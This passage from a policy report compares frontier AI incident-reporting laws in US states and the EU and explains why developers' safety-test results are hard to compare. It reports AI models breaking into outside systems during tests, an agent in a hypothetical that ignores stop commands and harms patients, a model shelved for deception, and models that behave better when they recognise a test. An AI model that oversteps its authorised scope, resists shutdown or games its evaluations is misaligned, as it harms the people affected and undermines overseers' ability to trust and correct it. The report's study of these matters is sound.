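| The same attack seriously injures 30 people | No, the toll is too low | Yes, the Code sets no minimum toll |
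| An unsupervised agent steals $1.2 billion | Yes | Probably, as a loss of human control |
| Criminals closely direct a model during a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage | Probably not, because humans supervised it | Yes, as a large-scale cyberattack |
| AI-run accounts manipulate voters in several countries | No | Yes, as harmful manipulation |

The supervised cyberattack does not meet the states' definition, although it would have if the model had caused the same $2 billion in damage on its own. A company could therefore omit from its California report the risk that criminals will use its model as a hacking tool, even though many people would expect to find it there. The company would have to assess that risk for the AI Office.

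CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and concluded that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state. It found much more agreement on how companies should manage risk, since all nine involved a safety framework, risk assessment, safeguards and some publication. A California report and an EU summary can therefore have the same headings but cover different dangers, which a reader could easily miss. If the hypothetical developer Alder publishes the California report and Birch publishes the EU summary, only Birch might mention manipulation, even if Alder's model is better at it.

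The states' figures at least give companies a common idea of how large a catastrophe must be, but not of how likely. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and one company might consider a yearly chance of one in 10,000 material while another does not.

### What counts as an incident, and when the clock starts

The incident deadlines run from 24 hours to 15 days, but they apply to different events. The three states require reports of a "critical safety incident", which is one of the following:

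- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

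Under these definitions, if a thief copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to file an incident report with the states unless the theft led to injury or catastrophe. The EU would expect a report within five days, because theft of the weights is a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. California's whistleblower rules have a broader definition, which also covers unauthorised access that leads to property damage or loss. An employee could therefore have legal protection for reporting an incident that the company had no duty to report.

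The Code's other deadlines also depend on the harm. Companies have two days to report disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 to report a death, and 15 to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections.

California gives companies 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. New York's period starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. Suppose a company sees alarming logs on 1 June and finishes its investigation on 14 June. Its report could be due by 4 June in New York and Illinois. In California, the company might argue that it discovered the incident only on 14 June and had until 29 June.

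All three states have the same rule that a company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That authority may not be the office that collects incident reports, so the earliest warning may go to people who have no other information about the model.

The public learns about incidents much later, and without company names. California's yearly summaries begin in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A reader could use them to see whether incidents were becoming more common, but not which company had the most.

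### What officials can see, and what violations cost

The three states allow the same redactions in published documents. A company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version for five years. Companies can still disagree about what counts as a trade secret. Alder might redact the number of attempts behind an attack success rate, while Birch publishes its own. The laws would allow both choices if Alder's redaction was necessary to protect a real trade secret, but readers would not have the detail they need to compare the two rates.

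Under the Illinois act, auditors get the full documents, but a company sends state officials a redacted copy of the audit report and can also redact the version it shows them on request. The act exempts unredacted reports in officials' possession from public records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain some. The EU's AI Office normally gets the full documents, which puts it in a stronger position than Illinois officials.

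Penalties differ even more. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so big companies face far larger maximum fines there than under the state laws. For a developer with $300 million in revenue, 3% is $9 million, so the €15 million maximum would apply. The state maximums apply to each violation, so a company that broke several rules could owe more than $1 million.

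### A release and an incident under each regime

Suppose that Alder trained its newest model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had $4 billion in revenue in 2027, while Birch used 4 × 10^25 operations and had $300 million. Alder is above every threshold, but Birch is above only the EU's. Both have signed the Code of Practice, take part in the Hiroshima framework, and sell their models in Europe and all three states.

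Each company releases its model on 1 March 2028. At 9 a.m. on 10 April, each learns that an agent running on its model has ignored commands to stop and changed the settings of hospital equipment. One patient has died in Munich and another in Chicago, and the agent is still running in other hospitals.

| Regime | Alder's release | Alder's incident | Birch's release | Birch's incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
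| **Hiroshima** | Nothing until the yearly report | Nothing until the yearly report, if Alder mentions it | As Alder | As Alder |
| **California** | Public transparency report by 1 March; in-house risk summaries every three months | Warning to an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on 11 April; report to the Office of Emergency Services by 25 April | Nothing | Nothing |
| **New York** | As California, with in-house summaries to New York's office | The same warning; report to the state office by 9 a.m. on 13 April | Nothing | Nothing |
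| **Illinois** | As New York, with machine-readable risk summaries | The same warning; report to the emergency management agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on 13 April | Nothing | Nothing |
| **EU** | Model Report to the AI Office by 1 March | Report to the AI Office by 20 April, because someone died | As Alder | As Alder |

A patient died in Chicago in both cases, but Illinois's frontier law requires a report only from Alder. Illinois and California encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models, while New York's law doesn't mention such incidents. Birch might still have to report the death under other laws, such as those on medical devices.

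Only the AI Office would receive detailed reports from both companies, so only its officials could compare what went wrong. If Illinois officials compared the companies by number of reports received, Alder would have one incident and Birch none. Counting reports this way would make a large company look more dangerous than a small one in any state with these thresholds.

If the agent had also caused serious and irreversible disruption to a hospital network that counts as critical infrastructure, both companies would have had to tell the AI Office by 12 April, before New York's deadline. The EU's ordinary deadline for a death, by contrast, is a week after New York's.

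### What Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The disclosures are useful to compare because the events were similar and the companies largely chose what to tell the public.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. It reports that the company began reviewing old tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. Anthropic had identified three incidents by the next day and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. It could not immediately reach one of them, and the other two had not noticed anything. It published its account on 30 July.

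On 5 August, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company's AI model had breached another company's systems during cybersecurity testing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026) counted it as the third such case in recent weeks. Meta attributed the incident to an error by its testing partner, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September, *The Indian Express* reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google had confirmed its own case.

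In the statement quoted by Reuters, Meta described the incident as "similar to previously reported instances with other companies". But Anthropic had already argued that its own incidents were quite different from OpenAI's, so readers could not tell which company's incidents Meta's resembled.

The companies' explanations are also hard to compare because a company may revise its own. In July, Anthropic presented its incidents mainly as operational failures, in which its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation in September after a closer study, and now thought that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A reader who compared this assessment with Meta's August statement might conclude that Anthropic had a problem with its models and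 Meta only with a contractor. But the difference could come entirely from how much each company investigated or published.

Readers can also calculate a rate from Anthropic's published figures, but it depends heavily on which runs they count. The July review found six runs with incidents among 141,006 test runs in which the models could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in a seventh run, among transcripts the review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no others as severe. Seven runs out of 481 million is about one in 69 million. The first rate is more useful for judging this kind of test, but a company that wanted to look safe could publish the second.

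#### How soon, and under what duty

Anthropic published its first account six days after it identified the three incidents, but much longer after they occurred. The earliest incident in the July account happened in April, and the one Anthropic disclosed in September happened in January. Anthropic would still have met a deadline that started at discovery. Every legal deadline in the table works roughly this way, so a company that never reviews its old tests can leave an incident undiscovered without breaching a deadline.

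Anthropic's July account doesn't mention any legal duty to report. California's law was in force but probably did not require these disclosures. None of the companies' accounts suggests deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion. Deception could also have triggered a report, but Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide what they did. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

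The EU requirements are less clear. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a break-in might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, which sets a five-day deadline. That deadline could bind Anthropic and Google but not Meta, which has not signed the Code. The deadline might not apply to tests of unreleased models. Anthropic published its account six days after it identified the incidents, but it may have told the AI Office privately before then.

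Another case became public because of an outside tester. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

### Whether one report can serve several regimes

A company can write nearly the same documents for all three states if it follows the strictest version of each rule. It would describe its practices in detail for New York, make its risk summaries machine-readable for Illinois, and report incidents within 72 hours. The states' incident forms cover the same four items: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved in-house use.

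The EU's Model Report is harder to combine with the others. It contains much of the information the states ask for about a new model, but also secrets that no company would publish. A company could keep one set of evidence and use it to prepare a full version for the AI Office and a shorter one for the public. It would have to check which risks belong in each, because the regimes define harm differently. For in-house models, the common report proposed by Delaney and colleagues would reduce duplication, but no regime has adopted it.

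#### Accepting federal standards

All three states have rules for accepting compliance with a federal standard in place of their own. Under the process described in Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a state agency first identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's rules. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard, and the state treats it as compliant for as long as it does so. A developer that makes this declaration and then violates the federal standard also violates state law.

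California and New York would accept a federal standard only for incident reporting. Illinois could accept one in place of its framework and audit rules too, but only if the standard also required comparable independent audits.

If Congress required companies to report incidents within 48 hours but did not require audits, California and New York could accept that standard, but Illinois could not. A 96-hour deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days but looser than New York's 72 hours, so California might be the only state to accept it. Companies could therefore still have two or three sets of duties under a federal rule.

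Recognition could also make comparison harder. A federal standard can qualify in California even if it does not require companies to send reports to the state. If Alder chose to follow the federal standard and Birch, by then large enough to be covered, followed the state's rules, California might receive only Birch's incident reports, and its yearly summary would omit Alder's incidents unless federal officials passed them on. New York avoids this problem by requiring companies to send it copies of their federal reports at the same time.

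The enacted state laws do not accept compliance with the EU's rules. A separate bill published by the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer with a substantially similar safety protocol meet one of the state's requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. This would spare companies some work, but Illinois residents might get less information if the state accepted a confidential report to the EU in place of a public one.

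#### Sharing reports between states

States could also share the reports they receive, so that a company would not have to submit the same report repeatedly. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. New York is a natural place to start because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services.

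Under New York's law, the office may send incident reports and summaries of in-house risk to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The California and Illinois provisions are narrower. They mention sending incident reports to the state's own legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but do not mention sharing summaries of in-house risk. New York could therefore become the main source of information about unreleased models for states without a frontier law.

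Confidentiality could be an obstacle to sharing reports with other states. New York exempts the reports it shares from its own public records law, but that exemption might not protect a copy held in another state. If a journalist there could obtain Alder's summary, Alder would have a reason to disclose less in the next one. New York could ask other states to guarantee confidentiality before it shares a report, but some might need new legislation to do that.

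Sharing would help officials most if New York also used its rule-making power to specify what the summaries must contain. Otherwise, an official in Ohio who received Alder's and Birch's summaries might find that one gave the number of in-house agents that had evaded monitoring and the other described the company's monitoring policy.

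## Why published safety results cannot be set side by side

No regime requires a common safety test, so each frontier developer decides which results to publish. Developers mostly report the same capability tests but different safety tests. Even when two developers use the same safety test, they may run it with different safeguards, allow different numbers of attempts or grade the answers differently.

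### How little the published results overlap

For its 2026 index, Stanford HAI checked which of 18 benchmarks the developers of seven leading models had reported results on. Nine measure general ability in areas such as mathematics and coding. The other nine cover safety and related concerns, including bias, false statements, hacking and resistance to harmful requests.

| Model | Capability tests reported (of 9) | Safety tests reported (of 9) |
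|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **All seven** | **36 of 63** | **5 of 63** |

*Counted from two tables by Stanford HAI.*

Developers filled 57% of the capability entries but only 8% of the safety entries. GPT-5.2's one safety result was on StrongREJECT, which no other developer in the table reported. So of the 21 pairs of models, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large could have had a safety test in common.

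A company with a blank entry may still have tested its model for safety. Gemini 3 has no safety results in the table, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found detailed sections on safety evaluations in Google's documentation for the model. The count also depends on which nine tests Stanford HAI chose. Most date from 2024 or earlier, so a company that had switched to newer tests would have blanks.

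Some risks are also hard to score the same way for every model. Stanford HAI gives the example of fairness, where a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a hospital. It considers jailbreak resistance and refusals of harmful requests easier to measure uniformly, but developers vary widely in whether and how they report those too.

Less prominent models have similar gaps. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics, but about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for three-quarters of popular models.

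The cards also had 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 of them, and evaluation information under 52. A researcher who searched every card for one heading would miss most of the relevant passages.

Mamirov and colleagues had AI models score the public documentation of 50 models. Each model could earn up to four points for documentation about deception, and together they earned 52 of 200 possible points. They earned 76 of 200 for documentation about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. These scores measure how much companies disclosed, not how safe their models were. A company that described in detail how often its model deceived users would score higher than one that published nothing about an honest model.

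Results can differ even when two organisations report the same measure for the same model. Reuel and colleagues found such scores more than 5% apart in 51.9% of the cases they could check. They could check few cases, because 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their database had a score from only one party. Different test settings might explain many of the gaps, but developers seldom publish them. In matched reports, outside evaluators filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and developers filled in none. These figures cover benchmarks of all kinds, so they may not apply equally to safety tests.

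### Two system cards from November 2026

Newer system cards contain much more safety testing than Stanford HAI's table might suggest. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, followed on 17 November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed both companies' cards in detail in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

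| Subject | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Expert teams did research tasks with Mythos 5.2, and graders scored their reports | One set of tests for OpenAI's "High" threshold and another for "Critical" |
| AI research | Assessment against Anthropic's own threshold, plus a report by METR | Tests for OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement |
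| Misuse | Tests of safeguards, influence campaigns and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads) | Tests of jailbreak resistance |
| Misbehaviour | Automated audit of behaviour, impossible tasks, escapes from test environments | Deception about obstacles, gaming of oversight, evasion of monitoring |
| Awareness of being tested | Signals inside the model, scored by an AI judge | The model's written reasoning about how it will be graded |
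| Outside testing of behaviour | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute |

*Selected tests, from Mowshowitz's two reviews and OpenAI's card.*

The two companies worry about much the same risks but measure them differently. The clearest overlap is that both use the same outside tester, but the institute's results would be comparable only if it gave both companies' models the same tasks under the same conditions. Gray Swan's attack tests come closer to meeting that condition because one team ran them on both GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

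Each company mainly compares a new model with its own earlier ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI also repeats tests from one system card to the next. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has many of the same headings as the original card. Readers can therefore tell whether OpenAI's models are improving by OpenAI's measures, but not whether they are better than Anthropic's.

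### Different tests for one risk

Two tests of the same risk can give very different impressions of a model. Stanford HAI describes two hallucination benchmarks. One measures how often models introduce false information when summarising documents, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental version, had a rate of 5.3%. The other consists of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law and health, and DeepSeek V3.2 had a rate of 82%. If DeepSeek published only the first figure and a competitor published a 40% rate on the second benchmark, the competitor's model would appear to hallucinate more than seven times as often, even though DeepSeek's rate on that benchmark was about twice as high.

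Companies also use tests that nobody else can run. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests taken from real use of its products and from red-teaming. These requests are probably more realistic than those in a public benchmark. But if OpenAI keeps them private, Anthropic cannot test Claude on them.

Shared benchmark names can also be misleading. In early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards two days apart, and both companies reported results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test how well a model can attack software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covered Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Because that ExploitBench score is the maximum, the benchmark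 can no longer show whether a later model is more dangerous.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a second test built on ExploitGym. OpenAI gave the model difficult problems and checked whether it declined to exploit a honeypot, a tempting target that it should leave alone. Success on this test is a sign of restraint, whereas a high score on the ordinary test is a sign of danger.

### Different elicitation and numbers of attempts

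A test can understate a model's abilities if participants struggle with the software around the model. In Anthropic's biology exercise, teams reported significant problems with the product and its tools, and the company wrote that these were not necessarily the model's fault. Another developer's teams might produce better work with an equally capable model because their tools worked.

The number of attempts can change a result even more. Suppose one attack on the model of Alder, a hypothetical developer, succeeds 2% of the time. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is then 1 − 0.98^*k*.

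| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

Alder could truthfully publish any of these figures as its attack success rate. The 2% figure might suit a customer worried about a careless employee who tries something once. The 87% figure is closer to what a regulator needs to know about a criminal who can run a script overnight.

Repeated attempts at the same request are not independent in practice. If an attack always worked on 2% of dangerous requests and never on the rest, trying each request 100 times would succeed no more often than trying it once. Companies would therefore have to measure the success rate at 100 attempts, not just state how many attempts they made.

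### Small samples and tests with no failures

Companies can also give very different amounts of evidence for the same result. Suppose Alder and Birch both report that testers found no failures. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians often use the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/*n*, as an upper bound on the failure rate.

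If Alder's model had no failures in 50 trials, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, compared with 0.3% for Birch's model if it had none in 1,000. A model that failed 2% of the time would have a 36% chance of passing all 50 of Alder's trials, and Alder would need about 150 trials without a failure to rule out a rate that high. Even at a rate of 0.3%, a model that received a million such requests a day would fail 3,000 times a day.

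Small samples also make observed failures hard to interpret. In a hacking exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. That is 21% of runs, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%.

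Test conditions also affect this comparison. Anthropic's July review of its own tests had found incidents at a rate nearly 5,000 times lower than the institute's. But the institute had deliberately given its model internet access, whereas Anthropic's models had reached the internet because of a configuration error. The institute tested one model, while Anthropic reviewed runs by several. They also counted different things, since an action can exceed the scope of a test without breaking into anyone's system.

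These bounds apply only under the conditions of the test. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised it to explain that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". For example, a thousand trials in English without a failure are weak evidence of how a model will handle requests in Welsh. OpenAI also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training but badly on something new.

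### Different versions and safeguards

The same model can be released as several systems with different levels of safety. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, so anyone can use it. Mythos is more permissive, and organisations with legitimate work in those fields can apply to use it. A safety result for one may therefore not hold for the other.

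SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a model's configuration can affect test results. SecureBio tested several variants of one checkpoint (a saved state of a model during or after training) on requests for help with evading biosecurity screening.

| Variant | Result on the screening-evasion requests |
|---|---|
| Early version without OpenAI's separate biology filters | The model rarely refused |
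| Updated version without those filters | The model refused every request |
| Versions with all the safeguards meant for release | Refused throughout |

SecureBio began testing on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November and released the model on 17 November. A company could have described the same underlying model as very poor or perfect at refusing these requests, depending on which variant it tested and when.

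Companies also differ in whether they leave safeguards on during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes turning off a model's cyber safeguards as standard practice in hacking tests. If one company follows that practice and another tests its finished product, the first company's model will probably look more dangerous.

### Different graders

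Most safety tests have no answer key, so a grader has to decide whether a response was harmful, useful or deceptive. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, test models that each give harmful responses 2% of the time. Both companies use AI graders that catch 90% of the harmful responses, but Alder's grader also wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe responses, while Birch's wrongly flags 3%. Alder would report a harmful response rate of 2.3%, and Birch would report a rate about twice as high, 4.7%, because of the difference between their graders.

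Even in one exercise, the result can depend on who makes the judgment. Anthropic asked participants and graders about the work that teams did with Mythos 5.2 in two scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. As quoted by Mowshowitz, the card gives these results:

- 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.
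- No report has ever scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

A company could publish the first two results to show that its model is useful, or the third to show that it is not yet dangerous. All three can be true, because a model can save experts a great deal of time and still leave them with a plan that would not work. But if Anthropic published only the feasibility score and OpenAI published only the time saved, nobody could compare their results.

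### Different thresholds for "high" risk

Companies turn their test results into risk levels that sound alike but have different definitions. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

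OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had both reached this level. This required judgment as well as measurement, since OpenAI had to decide how many systems count as "many". For the original GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined public and private benchmarks with experts' assessments.

OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement, while Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its own threshold for a similar risk. OpenAI's model may be better at speeding up AI research, or Anthropic may have set its threshold higher or interpreted it more generously. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision, and points out that METR had just estimated that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9.

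The same problem arises with biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, the company's second threshold for this risk, but complains that the card does not make clear what score would have been high enough. Mowshowitz describes such borderline decisions as "a function of vibes", although most of them turn out well. Thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

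#### When a model fails its own company's standard

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a failure is as hard to compare as a pass. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

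A customer cannot tell from this decision whether OpenAI's models are more dangerous than other companies' or OpenAI is more careful. A competitor with a lower standard could have released an equally deceptive model and truthfully announced that it had passed all the competitor's safety tests. To find out whether Claude or Gemini would have met OpenAI's standard, someone would have to run OpenAI's tests on them.

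California requires transparency reports only when a company releases a model, so they would not have filled this gap. The public is therefore likely to learn least about the models a company considers too unsafe to release.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose that Alder's and Birch's models both misbehave in 1% of the tasks they do not identify as tests, and in none of the tasks they do. If Alder's model identifies 40% of the tests and Birch's identifies 80%, their measured rates will be 0.6% and 0.2%. Birch's model would look three times as safe, though customers would see the same behaviour from both.

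OpenAI and Anthropic both report that this awareness is growing. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state, and had an AI judge score each transcript from its behavioural audit on a scale of 1 to 10. It found that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

Even these measures of awareness are not comparable. One of OpenAI's tests counts "verbalised metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model reasoning in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. A model that recognised that it was being tested but did not write this down would not be counted, though Anthropic's method might detect it. A lower percentage from OpenAI than from Anthropic would therefore not show that OpenAI's models were less aware of being tested.

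The 43% figure also does not measure how much the awareness matters. On Anthropic's scale, a score of 6 or higher means that awareness of the test was connected to a specific choice the model made. But cheema (2026) argues in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the model's other safety scores for the effect of awareness. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

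### Which obstacles a rule could remove

Requiring companies to publish everything they already know would remove some of these obstacles, but not all of them.

| Obstacle | What a rule could require | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Different tests | At least one common test for each major risk | Whether a good score means less harm in real use |
| Elicitation and attempts | Results at set numbers of attempts, with the same tools | What a more skilled tester could get from the model |
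| Small samples | The number of trials and failures | How the model behaves in situations nobody tested |
| Versions and safeguards | The exact version, with results for safeguards on and off | Whether the safeguards will withstand new attacks |
| Graders | A common grader, or a shared set of answers to check each grader against | How to grade work on which experts disagree |
| Thresholds | Common definitions of each level | What score makes a catastrophe likely |
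| Awareness of tests | A common measure of how often models show it | How a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching |

Regulators could start by asking companies to publish the number of trials, the number of attempts, the model version and the state of the safeguards for each test. Any company that has run a test properly knows these details, and they rarely help an attacker. Publishing them would have cleared up several of the misleading comparisons above.

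If every company had to test its models with the same tools and prompts, the results would be comparable, but the set-up might suit some models better than others and could miss dangerous abilities that appear only with specialised tools. A regulator could avoid this trade-off by requiring two results, one from the standard set-up and one from the company's best attempt to draw out the model's abilities.

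Risk thresholds are hard to set because they depend on evidence that does not yet exist. A regulator could order every company to call a model "high risk" if it scored above 60% on a particular biology test. Companies would then use the term consistently, but the regulator would still not know whether a model that scored 60% made an attack much more likely than one that scored 50%. To find out, researchers would need to study how much models help people carry out realistic tasks, and then estimate how often attackers fail for lack of that help.

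A rule on test awareness could do harm if regulators wrote it too early. If they set a maximum score for awareness, a company could meet it by training its model to stop showing signs that it had recognised a test. The model might still recognise the test and change its behaviour, but its safety results would look more trustworthy. Until researchers can reliably measure how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, regulators would learn more by asking companies to report awareness than by penalising them for it.

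## Whether companies disclose more when they are scored or bound by law

Companies already know most of the missing details about their safety tests but often choose not to publish them. Supporters of public scoring think bad grades will shame companies into disclosing more, while supporters of legislation think companies will disclose consistently only if the law requires it. There is some evidence for both. Scoring has brought out new information mostly from companies that agreed to take part, and several companies have written fuller safety frameworks since California's law took effect. But companies still rarely tell readers exactly what they changed.

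### How the Transparency Index works

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) lists 100 kinds of information about a company's main model, and the company can earn one point for publishing each. The score does not measure how safe the company is. Of the 100 points, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. Only five are listed under risks, though others concern safeguards, incidents and whistleblowers.

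Two researchers score each item separately, and in 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time. They then send the company a draft and invite corrections. That year, companies clarified or added to their disclosures on about 19 items each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. Some of that rise came from information the researchers had missed, so it wasn't all new disclosure.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
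|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 37 | 58 | 40 |
| **Highest score** | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| **Companies scored** | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| **Who compiled the information** | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |
| **Indicators** | Original 100 | Same 100 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged |

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that scoring leads companies to disclose more. The researchers asked companies to write reports that addressed all 100 indicators, and the companies published new information on 16.6 of them on average. Every company scored in both years published something new. However, the detailed request may have contributed as much to the rise as the fear of a bad score.

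The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because both the indicators and the set of companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter so that companies would earn points only for useful information. For example, a company could once earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. The 2025 edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, although five companies from 2024 had also dropped out.

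Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost two to six points, which the stricter indicators could easily explain. The indicators explain Meta's 29-point loss less convincingly, since every company faced the same ones. Mistral lost 37 points, but it had also stopped submitting its own report.

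Participation also fell by half, with only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted in 2025 submitting reports. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers still scored six of the companies that had not submitted reports, including Anthropic and xAI. They left out the other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, so a company can sometimes avoid a bad score by not submitting a report.

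Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the Index's 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, scoring may push large developers only as far as average disclosure. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and the researchers finished gathering information before SB 53 took effect, so the Index cannot yet show what the law changed.

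### Whether the graders agree

Two other groups grade companies on safety more directly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), using 37 indicators in six areas, from tests of dangerous capabilities to whistleblower policies. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

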